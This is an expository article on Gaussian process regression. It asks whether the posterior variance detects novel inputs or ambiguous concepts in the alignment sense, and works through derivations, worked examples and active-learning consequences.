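# Gaussian process posterior variance: a measure of novel inputs or of ambiguous concepts?

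## What are a Gaussian process and an ambiguous concept?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it mostly for regression, or predicting a number (a temperature, a price, the torque at a robot's joint) from an input, based on examples. For each new input, it gives a prediction and a variance, which indicates how far the true value might lie from the prediction. The variance has a short exact formula, which is rare among models this flexible, and people commonly interpret it as a measure of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

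A model can be uncertain about a new input for more than one reason, though. The training data may contain nothing similar. Or it may contain many similar inputs, but the labels (the outputs observed at the training inputs) may fit two or three rules that give different predictions for the new input. Anyone who wants a machine to ask what its teacher meant would want to know whether a Gaussian process's variance reveals this second kind of uncertainty.

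### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process assigns a random value f(x) to every input x such that the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a multidimensional bell curve. The mean of each value and the covariance of each pair describe this curve completely. (Two values have a large covariance when they tend to be high together and low together.) Two functions therefore specify the whole process (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter 2, "Regression"). One gives the mean at each input, which Rasmussen and Williams mostly set to zero. The other is the kernel, k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x').

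The modeler chooses the kernel, which encodes an assumption about which inputs are similar. Learning the value at x would tell us a lot about the value at x' when k(x, x') is large, and almost nothing when it is near zero. Similarity need not mean distance in the everyday sense. For photographs, one kernel might treat two pictures as similar when their overall brightness matches, and another when they contain the same shapes.

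For inputs that are numbers, the usual first choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

```
k(x, x') = exp( -|x - x'|^2 / (2 L^2) )
```

The covariance equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant L is the length-scale, roughly how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values can differ much. The covariance is 0.61 for inputs one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a chapter in an online textbook, compares the inputs 5 and 10. With a length-scale of 0.1, the function's values at these inputs are essentially uncorrelated, while with a length-scale of 10 their covariance is 0.88.

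Fitting a Gaussian process with the wrong length-scale can distort its uncertainty. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a process with length-scale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fitted the same data with other length-scales, adjusting the remaining settings each time. At a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise shrank to almost nothing, so the function bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points with slightly different values, and the error bars grew quickly away from the data. At a length-scale of 3, the fitted function varied slowly and the noise rose to a standard deviation of 0.89. The data were the same in every fit, so the uncertainty differed only because the assumptions about similarity and noise had changed.

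### What the data do to it

The prior is the distribution over functions that the kernel describes before any data are observed. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate the effect of data by imagining that we draw functions from the prior and discard every one that disagrees with the observations. The remaining functions make up the posterior. This procedure would be far too slow in practice, but the posterior can be computed directly because a Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian after conditioning on some of its components.

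Suppose each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise with variance s^2. Collect the n training labels in a vector y. Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, I the identity matrix of the same size, and k_x the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean m(x) and the posterior variance v(x) are:

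```
m(x) = k_x^T (K + s^2 I)^-1 y
v(x) = k(x, x) - k_x^T (K + s^2 I)^-1 k_x
```

The posterior mean is the prediction, a weighted sum of the labels. The posterior variance is the variance of f(x) after conditioning on the data. It equals the prior variance k(x, x) minus a nonnegative term for the information that the observations provide about f(x). The label vector y appears only in the formula for the mean.

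Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with a single training input, a prior variance of 1, a kernel value of 0.9 between x and that input, no noise, and an observed value of 1.2. The mean at x is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.44. So f(x) lies between 0.64 and 1.52 with a probability of roughly two thirds. If the kernel value were 0.95, the mean would be 1.14 and the interval would narrow to between 0.83 and 1.45. With a kernel value of 0, the observation would have no effect, and f(x) would keep its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

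Rasmussen and Williams plot three functions drawn from the posterior after five noise-free observations. All three curves pass through all five points. They separate between the points and separate further beyond the outermost ones, until their spread is as wide as it was under the prior. The posterior variance v(x) is the variance of the heights of such curves at x, taken over the whole posterior. It is large where data are missing because many different curves remain possible there.

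*Novelty* means how poorly the training inputs cover a new input, with similarity measured by the kernel, so it depends on the kernel as well as the data. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 25, an input at 40 is novel under a length-scale of 2, because its covariance with even the nearest possible training input is practically zero. Under a length-scale of 30, that covariance could be as high as 0.88, and the input would hardly count as novel.

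### The parable of the tanks

The idea of an ambiguous concept comes from writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, introduces "inductive ambiguity" with an old fable about a neural network trained to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. The photographs with tanks all date from sunny days, and the photographs of the same place without tanks all date from cloudy ones. The network separates the two sets, but it has learned to distinguish sunshine from cloud, or merely bright pictures from dim ones.

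This story probably never happened, though it is useful as a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the story's history, collects dozens of retellings and finds no primary source for any of them. The retellings disagree about the decade, the army, the camera and even the weather. The story most likely began at a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the published work that best matches the talk even used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

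The labeled photographs fit several concepts equally well. The person who assembled them may have had in mind camouflaged tanks, sunny days, or pictures with brighter pixels. Brightness is by far the simplest of these, so a learner that prefers simple rules would settle on it with no sign that anything was wrong. A person looking at the same photographs might notice the ambiguity and ask, "Which of these categories did you mean?" If the question were hard to put into words, the person could make new pictures whose labels would depend on which concept was meant. Arbital and the 2016 alignment research agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues both describe the goal of an algorithm that can do the same.

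Resolving an ambiguous concept means finding out which concept the user intends. This differs from the more familiar task in which an algorithm asks about borderline cases to find exactly where one concept's boundary lies. Arbital describes what would happen if a learner meant to recognize tanks had already settled on brightness and began to ask about borderline cases. It would show the user meaningless fields of pixels at middling levels of illumination, and the user, with no idea what was going on, would answer "not a tank" each time. The learner would end up with a very accurate threshold for brightness, but its questions would not have tested whether brightness was the right concept.

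*Concept ambiguity* occurs when several hypotheses (complete rules from inputs to labels) fit the labelled data but give different labels to a new input. It therefore depends on the input. If all the labelled tanks were photographed on sunny days, the candidate hypotheses all give the label "tank" to a new photograph of a tank on a sunny day, so that photograph isn't ambiguous. They give different labels to a photograph of a tank under heavy cloud.

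Whether a concept is ambiguous under this definition also depends on which hypotheses are considered. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey of how learning algorithms represent uncertainty, explain this through the version space, the set of hypotheses that make no mistakes on the training data. In one example, each hypothesis is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive. If the rectangles must line up with the axes, those in the version space agree on only two of the three query points. Allowing tilted rectangles as well adds hypotheses to the version space, and its members then disagree on all three points, although the data are the same. Similarly, someone who had never considered weather as the intended concept would see no ambiguity in the tank photographs.

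### Disagreement in bits

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which no further information would remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The outcome of a fair coin flip is aleatorically uncertain, while whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" is epistemically uncertain to anyone who does not know the word. In Gaussian process regression, they classify the noise variance s^2 as aleatoric and the rest of the predictive variance, v(x), as epistemic. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* does the same.

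Concept ambiguity is a lack of knowledge too, and there is a standard way to put a number on it. Take a finite set of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the weight on hypothesis h after seeing the data, and p(y | x, h) the probability that h gives to label y at input x. The mutual information between the hypothesis and the label at x is:

```
I(x) = H[ sum_h p(h) p(y | x, h) ]  -  sum_h p(h) H[ p(y | x, h) ]

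where H[p] = - sum_y p(y) log2 p(y)
```

H is the entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the entropy of the label after averaging over the hypotheses. The second is the entropy that would remain on average if one knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is how much learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use it to choose which input to have labelled next. It is high for inputs where the average prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis is confident, which they interpret as disagreement among the hypotheses.

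Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A flip is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the first term is 1 bit. Each hypothesis fixes the outcome, so the second term is 0. One flip therefore gives 1 bit of information, which is enough to tell which coin it is. If the coin is instead known to be fair, a flip is just as hard to predict, but both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. If the two equally likely hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, a flip gives about 0.53 bits.

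The tank photographs work like the two-headed or two-tailed coin. If "tank" and "bright picture" have equal weight, the label of a tank under cloud gives 1 bit of information, while the label of another tank in sunshine gives none. The amount depends on the weights as well as on which concepts fit. If brightness has 99% of the weight because it is much simpler, the cloudy tank's label gives only 0.08 bits, although both concepts still fit every photograph perfectly. Arbital's entry warns against letting the simplest explanation take most of the probability in this way.

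Researchers apply the same score to Gaussian processes, among other models. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) explains it as a preference for points where predictions are uncertain because of "diverging hypotheses". The curves in a Gaussian process posterior are hypotheses that all fit the data to within the noise, and the posterior variance v(x) measures how widely they disagree at x. The variance might therefore seem to detect ambiguous concepts.

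But concept ambiguity is defined by which concepts the labels rule out, and the formula for v(x) contains no labels. Can v(x) still show whether several concepts fit the labels?

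## Why does the posterior variance ignore the labels?

With a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise of known variance, replacing every label with a different number leaves the posterior variance v(x) unchanged at every input. Rasmussen and Williams note in *Regression* that the variance "does not depend on the observed targets, but only on the inputs", and attribute this to a property of the Gaussian distribution.

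### Two training points

Take a regression in one dimension with the squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1, no noise, and two training inputs, 0 and 1. Call this the two-point example. The kernel value between the training inputs is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. A new input at 0.5 has a kernel value of 0.8825 with each of them, and a new input at 3 has kernel values of 0.0111 with the input 0 and 0.1353 with the input 1. Putting these into the formulas for the mean and the variance gives:

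```
at x = 0.5:   m = 0.5493 y_1 + 0.5493 y_2
              v = 1 - (0.5493 × 0.8825 + 0.5493 × 0.8825) = 0.030

at x = 3:     m = -0.1123 y_1 + 0.2034 y_2
              v = 1 - (-0.1123 × 0.0111 + 0.2034 × 0.1353) = 0.974
```

The same weights appear in both lines. They are the entries of (K + s^2 I)^-1 k_x. Multiplying them by the labels gives the mean, and multiplying them by the kernel values gives the amount by which the data reduce the variance. Three sets of labels then give these predictions:

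| Labels at 0 and 1 | Mean at 0.5 | Variance at 0.5 | Mean at 3 | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.10 | 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.974 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.030 | −0.32 | 0.974 |
| 100 and −100 | 0 | 0.030 | −31.6 | 0.974 |

The first pair of labels suggests a nearly flat function and the second a steep fall. Under this prior, the labels (1, −1) at inputs one length-scale apart have about a seventh of the probability density of (1, 1). In the third pair, each label lies a hundred prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and anyone who saw such labels would conclude that the kernel was wrong. The posterior standard deviation at 0.5 is 0.17 for all three pairs.

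The labels carry evidence about whether the model is good. This evidence appears in the marginal likelihood, which is the density the prior assigns to the observed labels, but not in v(x).

### Conditioning a joint Gaussian

Before we see any data, the training labels and the function's value at a new input x are jointly Gaussian. Each label is a function value plus independent noise, so the noise variance adds to the diagonal of K and changes nothing else:

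```
[ y    ]         (  [ 0 ]     [ K + s^2 I    k_x     ]  )
[ f(x) ]  ~   N  (  [ 0 ]  ,  [ k_x^T        k(x, x) ]  )
```

Now split f(x) into the part that a weighted sum of the labels can predict and a remainder r:

```
f(x) = a^T y + r,     where a = (K + s^2 I)^-1 k_x
```

This choice of weights makes the covariance between r and the labels zero:

```
cov(r, y) = k_x^T - a^T (K + s^2 I) = k_x^T - k_x^T = 0
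```

For most random variables, zero covariance is a weak statement. It rules out a linear relationship and leaves room for others. Jointly Gaussian variables are special because zero covariance makes them independent. Learning y therefore tells us nothing at all about r, and r has the same distribution after we see the labels as it had before. Its variance is:

```
var(r) = k(x, x) - k_x^T (K + s^2 I)^-1 k_x = v(x)
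```

Once we know y, the term a^T y is a constant. It sets the mean, which is linear in the labels, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from r. The formula for var(r) is a Schur complement, which is what remains of one block of a covariance matrix after subtracting the part that another block accounts for. This formula contains entries of the covariance matrix and no observed values.

The argument holds for any number of new inputs at once, so the covariances between test points don't depend on the labels either. In the two-point example, the posterior covariance between f(0.5) and f(1.5) is −0.057 under all three sets of labels. It is negative because the two inputs lie on either side of the training input at 1, where the function's value is known. Rasmussen and Williams explain that a smooth function that is below its mean on one side of such a point tends to be above it on the other.

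A Gaussian process posterior consists of a mean function and a covariance function, and only the mean function depends on the labels. If we drew a thousand curves from the posterior for the labels (1, 1), we could turn them into a sample from the posterior for (1, −1) by adding the same curve, the difference between the two means, to each of them. Changing the labels therefore shifts all the curves together, without changing their spread or splitting them into two groups.

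Other priors behave differently, as a very small one shows. Suppose only three functions are possible, all equally likely, and we care about two inputs, a and b:

| Function | Value at a | Value at b |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 1 |
| f2 | 1 | −1 |
| f3 | −1 | 0 |

A noise-free label of 1 at a leaves f1 and f2, which have different values at b, and the variance at b is then 1. A label of −1 leaves only f3, and the variance at b is 0. The values at a and b have zero covariance, so a Gaussian process with the same means and covariances would give a variance of 2/3 at b for either label. This is the average of the true variances over the two labels (1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3), but it is wrong for each label.

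In the three-function prior, the label 1 leaves a concept ambiguity at b and the label −1 leaves none.

### The same result from linear regression

A second derivation starts from the parameters of a model. Let f(x) = φ(x)^T w, where φ(x) is a vector of fixed features of the input (for instance 1, x and x^2) and w is a vector of unknown weights with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and covariance S. Write φ_i for the features of the i-th training input. With Gaussian noise of variance s^2, the log-likelihood of the labels is a sum of squared errors, which expands into:

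```
log p(y | w) = - (1/2) w^T [ sum_i φ_i φ_i^T / s^2 ] w
               + w^T [ sum_i φ_i y_i / s^2 ]
               + terms without w
```

Of the terms in the log-likelihood that depend on w, only the linear one contains the labels. The quadratic term, which sets the curvature, depends only on the features and the noise variance. As a function of one weight, the log-likelihood is a downward-opening parabola. Changing the labels can shift the parabola horizontally and vertically, but does not change its width.

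Bayes' rule adds the log of the prior, which is another quadratic with fixed curvature. The posterior over the weights is therefore Gaussian, and its precision matrix A (the inverse of its covariance) is the sum of the two curvatures:

```
A    = S^-1 + sum_i φ_i φ_i^T / s^2
mean = A^-1 sum_i φ_i y_i / s^2
v(x) = φ(x)^T A^-1 φ(x)
```

Each training input adds an outer product of its features to the precision matrix of the weights. This reduces our uncertainty about the weights in the direction of those features, by the same amount whatever the label is.

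Suppose f(x) = wx, where w has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1, and we take measurements at the inputs 1 and 2. The posterior precision of w is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so its variance is 1/6 and v(x) = x^2/6. The labels 1 and 2 lie exactly on the line with slope 1 and give w a posterior mean of 5/6. The labels 20 and −10 are far from any line through the origin. They give a posterior mean of 0, with residuals twenty and ten times the noise's standard deviation, but the variance of w is still 1/6. The poor fit doesn't increase the variance because we fixed the noise variance in advance, and the model can't revise it.

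The two derivations describe the same model. Setting k(x, x') = φ(x)^T S φ(x') and applying a standard identity for inverting matrices turns φ(x)^T A^-1 φ(x) into the Schur complement. Rasmussen and Williams add that every valid kernel corresponds to some set of features, though the squared-exponential kernel needs infinitely many. So the regression argument covers Gaussian processes generally. In practice, people use the kernel form when there are more features than data points, because the matrix it inverts has one row per training input instead of one per feature.

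In work on neural networks that choose their own training data, Cohn applies the precision update with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters in place of φ. The update is then only an approximation, and it assumes that the current network is already fairly good. The gradient also depends on the network's parameters, which the labels have shaped.

### What the result depends on

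The proofs use three assumptions. The prior over functions must be Gaussian, because otherwise zero covariance would not imply independence. The noise must be Gaussian with a variance known in advance, because otherwise the log-likelihood would not have constant curvature. The kernel must not change in response to the data. The noise variance may differ between inputs if it is known in advance for each one. The prior mean may be nonzero, since this only requires subtracting a fixed function from the labels.

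In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that the kernel is fixed in advance. People usually choose the kernel's settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which depends on the labels, and then compute means and variances as though those settings had been known all along. Dive into Deep Learning describes this procedure and gives an example in which 50 noisy points from a sum of two sine waves lead to a length-scale of 0.299 and a noise standard deviation of 0.24, where the true noise was 0.25. Different labels at the same inputs could have led to different settings and therefore different error bars. The textbook calls this an implicit dependence.

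The labels affect the posterior variance only through the hyperparameters, which are fitted to all the labels together and shared by all inputs. For the same training inputs, two sets of labels that lead to the same length-scale, signal variance and noise produce identical variances everywhere.

Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call this property "a somewhat disappointing feature" of the Gaussian process, while noting that it holds for a given kernel. Their alternative puts a prior on the kernel, and its predictive covariances depend on the training labels. Classification with a Gaussian process also breaks the second assumption, because class labels do not have Gaussian noise.

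Labels could also affect the variance through the choice of inputs. If someone looks at the first ten labels before deciding where to measure next, the training inputs depend on those labels, and so does v(x). But for a given list of inputs, however it was chosen, v(x) does not depend on the labels. Whether looking first helps is a question about experimental design.

### Choosing all the data in advance

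Return to the two-point example and suppose we could make one more noise-free measurement, at the input 2. How much would it reduce our uncertainty at 3? Cohn's paper gives the formula, here with the noise variance written as s^2:

```
reduction in v(3) = cov(f(2), f(3))^2 / (v(2) + s^2)
```

The posterior covariance between f(2) and f(3) is 0.498 and v(2) is 0.547, so a measurement at 2 will reduce the variance at 3 by 0.454, from 0.974 to 0.519. We can calculate this before making the measurement, and the reduction will be the same whatever value we observe.

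The same holds for the information in a whole set of measurements. Between the function f and the labels y at n chosen inputs, the mutual information is again a difference of two entropies. Before we know f, the labels have covariance K + s^2 I. Once we know f, only the noise remains, with covariance s^2 I. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant that depends only on n, and the constants cancel:

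```
I(y; f) = (1/2) log2 det(K + s^2 I) - (1/2) log2 det(s^2 I)
        = (1/2) log2 det(I + K / s^2)      (in bits)
```

The determinant is small when the rows of K are nearly identical, so redundant inputs give less information. For example, with a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, one measurement gives 1.73 bits. Measuring twice at the input 0 gives 2.20 bits, measuring at 0 and 1 gives 3.20, and measuring at 0 and 3 gives 3.46, almost twice the value for one measurement.

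We can also add up the total one input at a time. Given the measurements so far, one more at x adds (1/2) log2(1 + v(x)/s^2) bits. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), a paper on how a learner should pick its next data point, centres on criteria of this kind. The tutorial for laplax, a software library that attaches error bars to neural networks, implements the formula and concludes that the most informative place to measure is where the standard deviation is largest. This assumes the same noise everywhere. MacKay notes that one advantage of measuring information this way is that the choice of data does not depend on what decisions or tests the results will later serve.

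Since v(x) doesn't depend on the labels, neither does the information gained from each measurement. There is therefore no benefit in waiting to see the labels before choosing the next input, which may seem odd for something called active learning. A strategy that chooses each input based on the labels so far will end up with one of several lists of inputs, depending on how the labels turn out. The information gained from each list depends only on its inputs, so the strategy's expected gain is an average over the lists and can't exceed the gain from the best one. With enough computation, we can find the best list at the start and request all its labels at once.

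With the three-function prior this is false. A measurement of −1 at a identifies the function, yielding log2(3) = 1.58 bits, so no second measurement is needed. A measurement of 1 yields only 0.58 bits, and it then makes sense to measure at b. The value of measuring at b therefore depends on the result at a. Similarly, when a person is trying to find out which of several concepts a teacher has in mind, a good second question depends on which concepts the first answer ruled out. With a Gaussian process whose settings are fixed, the second question is the same whatever the first answer.

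Pourhabib (2026) proves in *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* that finding the best list is NP-complete when the list may contain at most one input from each of several groups, so no efficient exact method is known. The usual shortcut is to add the input with the largest gain at each step. Information gain never falls as inputs are added, and each new input adds less as the list grows, a result that Pourhabib credits to Krause and Guestrin. These two facts guarantee that the shortcut obtains at least half of the best possible information under the group constraint.

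In Pourhabib's application, a language model translates English questions into database queries. Its prompt includes a few worked examples, which an expert must write by hand. The aim is to choose which questions the expert should answer. A Gaussian process over numerical representations of the questions models how accurate the language model will be on each, and the selection rule picks the questions that would reveal most about this accuracy.

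The score used to choose the next question depends on the kernel matrix, the noise variances and the locations of the annotated questions, but not on the measured accuracies. With the kernel's settings and the noise held fixed, the system would pick the same next question whether the language model had got everything right so far or everything wrong. Repeated failures on questions about inventory, for example, wouldn't lead it to send more of them to the expert. Pourhabib points out that labels affect the choice only between rounds, if someone uses them to re-estimate the kernel's settings or the noise, and so classes the method as an experimental design with data-driven settings, not as a learner that adapts to labels.

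The experiments used a company's supply-chain questions and the public benchmark BIRD. With the same number of expert answers, the selected examples led to better database queries than examples chosen at random or by distance. Further controls traced the gain to the limit of one example per topic in each batch. In the evaluations that used known correct answers, picking a question at random within each topic did as well as the full method, and weighting by noise made no measurable difference. Since random and distance-based selection also ignore the labels, these comparisons don't show whether a rule that responded to labels would have done better.

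MacKay had already pointed out that all such criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, which he thought might be their main weakness. In Pourhabib's setting the true covariance is unknown, and the paper derives how much a wrong kernel can weaken the guarantee for step-by-step selection. On both sets of questions, the possible loss was too large for the guarantee to provide any useful information about the numbers. The variances don't reveal a wrong kernel either, because, as with the labels 100 and −100, they stay the same however badly the predictions fail.

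## What does the posterior variance measure?

When the kernel and noise are fixed, v(x) does not depend on the labels, so it can only measure how x relates to the training inputs. It is roughly the distance from x to the data, as people often say, but the distance is between functions, and the kernel determines it.

### A distance between functions

The kernel function of an input x is the function k(·, x), which maps any input x' to k(x', x). For the squared-exponential kernel, it is a bell-shaped bump centred on x. Weighted sums of kernel functions and the limits of such sums make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

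This space has an inner product, which plays the role of the dot product between ordinary vectors and so gives functions lengths and angles. The inner product of the kernel functions of x and x' is k(x, x'). It follows that we can read off the value of any function f in the space at x by taking its inner product with the kernel function of x:

```
< f, k(·, x) > = f(x)
```

Now try to imitate the kernel function of a new input x with a weighted sum of the kernel functions of the training inputs. With weights a, the squared distance between the two is:

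```
|| k(·, x) - sum_i a_i k(·, x_i) ||^2  =  k(x, x) - 2 a^T k_x + a^T K a
```

The best weights are a = K^-1 k_x, and substituting them gives k(x, x) − k_x^T K^-1 k_x, which is v(x) without noise. The noise-free posterior variance is therefore the squared distance between the kernel function of x and its projection onto the span of the training inputs' kernel functions. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give this derivation and point out that the same projection produces the posterior mean. With noise, v(x) is the minimum over the weights of the squared distance plus a penalty, s^2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is there because large weights on noisy labels would amplify the noise.

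In the two-point example, with noise-free training inputs at 0 and 1, the kernel function centred at 0.5 has a squared length of 1. Approximating it with only the kernel function centred at 0 leaves a squared distance of 0.221. Using the kernel functions at both training inputs, each with a weight of 0.549, leaves 0.030. The input 1.5 is also half a length-scale from its nearest training input, but both training inputs lie on the same side of it, and its squared distance is 0.151. So two inputs equally far from their nearest training input can have posterior variances that differ by a factor of about five.

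### Leverage

The linear kernel, k(x, x') = x^T x', describes functions f(x) = w^T x with independent weights of variance 1. The distance between two kernel functions is then the ordinary distance between the two input vectors, and without noise, v(x) is the squared perpendicular distance from x to the subspace that the training inputs span.

Suppose the only training input is (1, 1). The input (100, 100) lies on the line through (1, 1) and the origin, so its variance is zero. The input (1, 0) is far closer to the data but has a variance of 0.5. This is because a linear function's value at (100, 100) must be a hundred times its value at (1, 1), while its value at (1, 0) is the first weight alone, and the training point determines only the sum of the two weights.

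With noisy labels, the linear kernel leads to a quantity that statisticians have long used in regression. Write X for the matrix with one training input per row. As the prior on the weights becomes very wide, v(x)/s^2 approaches:

```
x^T (X^T X)^-1 x
```

This is the leverage of x. For a training input, it equals how much the fitted value changes when we raise that input's label by one unit. If f(x) = wx and we measure at the inputs 1 and 2, the leverages are 1/5 and 4/5. The measurement at 2 has more influence on the slope because it is further from the origin. The leverages add up to 1, the number of weights in the model.

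Kernel methods have a version of this that takes the prior into account. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) defines the ridge leverage score of a training input as the posterior variance there divided by the noise variance. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) describes these scores as a weighted form of the classical ones and notes that their sum is the model's effective dimension. With a prior variance of 1 on w and a noise variance of 1, the scores at the inputs 1 and 2 are 1/6 and 4/6. They sum to 5/6 rather than 1 because the prior supplies some of the information about the single weight. When a dataset is too large to use in full, some algorithms sample a subset in proportion to such scores. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) uses the relation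 between the scores and the posterior variance to do this with estimated variances.

The posterior variance corresponds to the leverage of a measurement in a regression, not to its residual. Anyone checking a regression for suspicious measurements looks at the two separately, because a measurement with high leverage may lie exactly on the fitted line and one with low leverage may lie far from it.

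### Far inputs with little variance

Some kernels assign almost no variance to inputs that are very far from the data in the ordinary sense. Suppose we model the temperature at some place as a function of the time t in hours, with the periodic kernel:

```
k(t, t') = exp( -2 sin^2( π (t - t') / 24 ) )
```

Times 0 and 240 hours have identical kernel functions because both are midnight. After one noise-free measurement at time 0, the variance is 0.98 at noon on the first day and zero ten days after the measurement. A more realistic model would let the daily pattern drift, for instance by multiplying this kernel by a squared-exponential one with a length-scale of 1,000 hours. The variance would then still be 0.98 at noon on the first day, but 0.06 ten days after the measurement.

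The small variance at midnight ten days later is correct if temperatures repeat in this way. If they don't, v(x) will be far too small there.

For many common kernels, a dense covering of nearby training inputs guarantees a small variance. Kanagawa and colleagues review bounds based on the fill distance h, the radius of the largest hole near x that contains no training input. For kernels of the Matérn family, which describe functions of limited smoothness, the noise-free variance is at most a constant times h^(2α) once h is small enough, where α sets the smoothness. Halving h divides this bound by 8 when α is 3/2 and by 32 when α is 5/2. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound shrinks exponentially as h decreases. However, the variance can also be small when there are no data near x, as the temperature example shows.

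These bounds also imply that a smoother kernel can give smaller error bars for the same inputs. Kanagawa and colleagues caution against preferring smoother kernels for this reason, since the true function may be rougher than the kernel assumes.

### Disagreement among functions that fit

We can also read the variance as a measure of how much the hypotheses that fit the data disagree, which is closer to what concept ambiguity requires. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and together they take every possible value at x, so we need to limit which curves count before we can measure their disagreement.

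The RKHS norm, the length of a function in the kernel's space, measures how complex the function is by the kernel's standard. Under the squared-exponential kernel, for example, functions that bend sharply have a large norm. A sum of kernel functions with weights c has the squared norm c^T K c. The noise-free posterior mean has the weights K^-1 y, so its squared norm is y^T K^-1 y, the smallest of any function that passes through all the labels.

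Now take all the functions that match every label exactly and have a norm of at most B. Their values at x fill the interval:

```
m(x)  ±  sqrt( v(x) ) × sqrt( B^2 - y^T K^-1 y )
```

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, trace this result to work by Weinberger and Golomb in 1959. To prove it, let f be any of these functions and let g = f − m be its difference from the posterior mean. Then g is zero at every training input, so it is orthogonal to every training input's kernel function. Since m is a weighted sum of those kernel functions, g is orthogonal to m too, and Pythagoras' theorem gives:

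```
||f||^2 = ||m||^2 + ||g||^2,     so     ||g||^2 <= B^2 - y^T K^-1 y
```

Let r be the residual from the projection, the part of the kernel function of x that the training inputs' kernel functions can't imitate. Its squared length is v(x). Since g is orthogonal to the part that they can imitate:

```
g(x) = < g, k(·, x) > = < g, r >
```

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |g(x)| is at most ||g|| sqrt(v(x)), so f(x) lies inside the interval. The functions also reach every value in the interval. The residual r is zero at every training input and has the value v(x) at x, so adding a multiple of r to m changes the value at x but not the values at the training inputs. We can increase the multiple until the norm of the sum reaches B, which happens exactly when its value at x reaches an end of the interval.

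The labels affect the width of the interval only through the number y^T K^-1 y, which is the same for every x. Here is the two-point example with B = 3:

| Labels at 0 and 1 | y^T K^-1 y | Possible values at 0.5 | Possible values at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.24 | 1.10 ± 0.49 | 0.09 ± 2.75 |
| 1 and −1 | 5.08 | 0 ± 0.35 | −0.32 ± 1.95 |
| 100 and −100 | 50,830 | none | none |

Changing the labels from (1, 1) to (1, −1) multiplies the half-width by 0.71 at both inputs, so the interval at 3 stays 5.7 times as wide as the interval at 0.5. The labels therefore cannot change which inputs rank as most uncertain, provided at least one function fits within the limit.

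The steeper labels give the narrower interval because fitting them uses more of the allowed norm, which leaves less for variation between and beyond the training inputs. For the third pair, the smallest norm of any function through 100 and −100 is 225, so no function with a norm of at most 3 fits, and the kernel or the limit must be wrong.

In practice, we don't know B. Lahr and colleagues list the need to know it as a limitation of their bounds, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) develops a way to estimate it from the samples. A crude rule would set B to twice the smallest norm that fits the labels. In the two-point example, the half-width at 0.5 would then be 0.34 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.68 for (1, −1), so the steeper labels would now give the wider interval. The labels would still widen or narrow the intervals by the same factor at every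 input, much as they do in models that estimate the prior's scale from the labels.

To handle noise, Lahr and colleagues limit both the norm of the function and the total energy of the noise. For a fixed noise setting, their interval has the same form as before, a standard deviation that doesn't depend on the labels times one number that does. But the tightest interval uses a different noise setting at each x, and the best setting may depend on the labels. Suppose there is a single training input, the norm is at most 1, and the noise is at most 0.5 in size. Two new inputs have kernel values of 0.5 and 0 with the training input. If the label is 0, the possible values at both run from −1 to 1. If the label is 0.5, the first interval shrinks to between −0.87 and 1 and the second doesn't change. So the labels can break a tie between two inputs, and the exact claim about rankings holds only without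 noise or with a fixed noise setting.

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, derive the same disagreement from prediction error. They show that, without noise, the posterior standard deviation at x is the largest error the posterior mean can make there when the true function has a norm of at most 1. This matches the interval above with B = 1 and every label equal to zero, where fitting the data uses none of the allowed norm. For any true function, the error is at most its norm times sqrt(v(x)).

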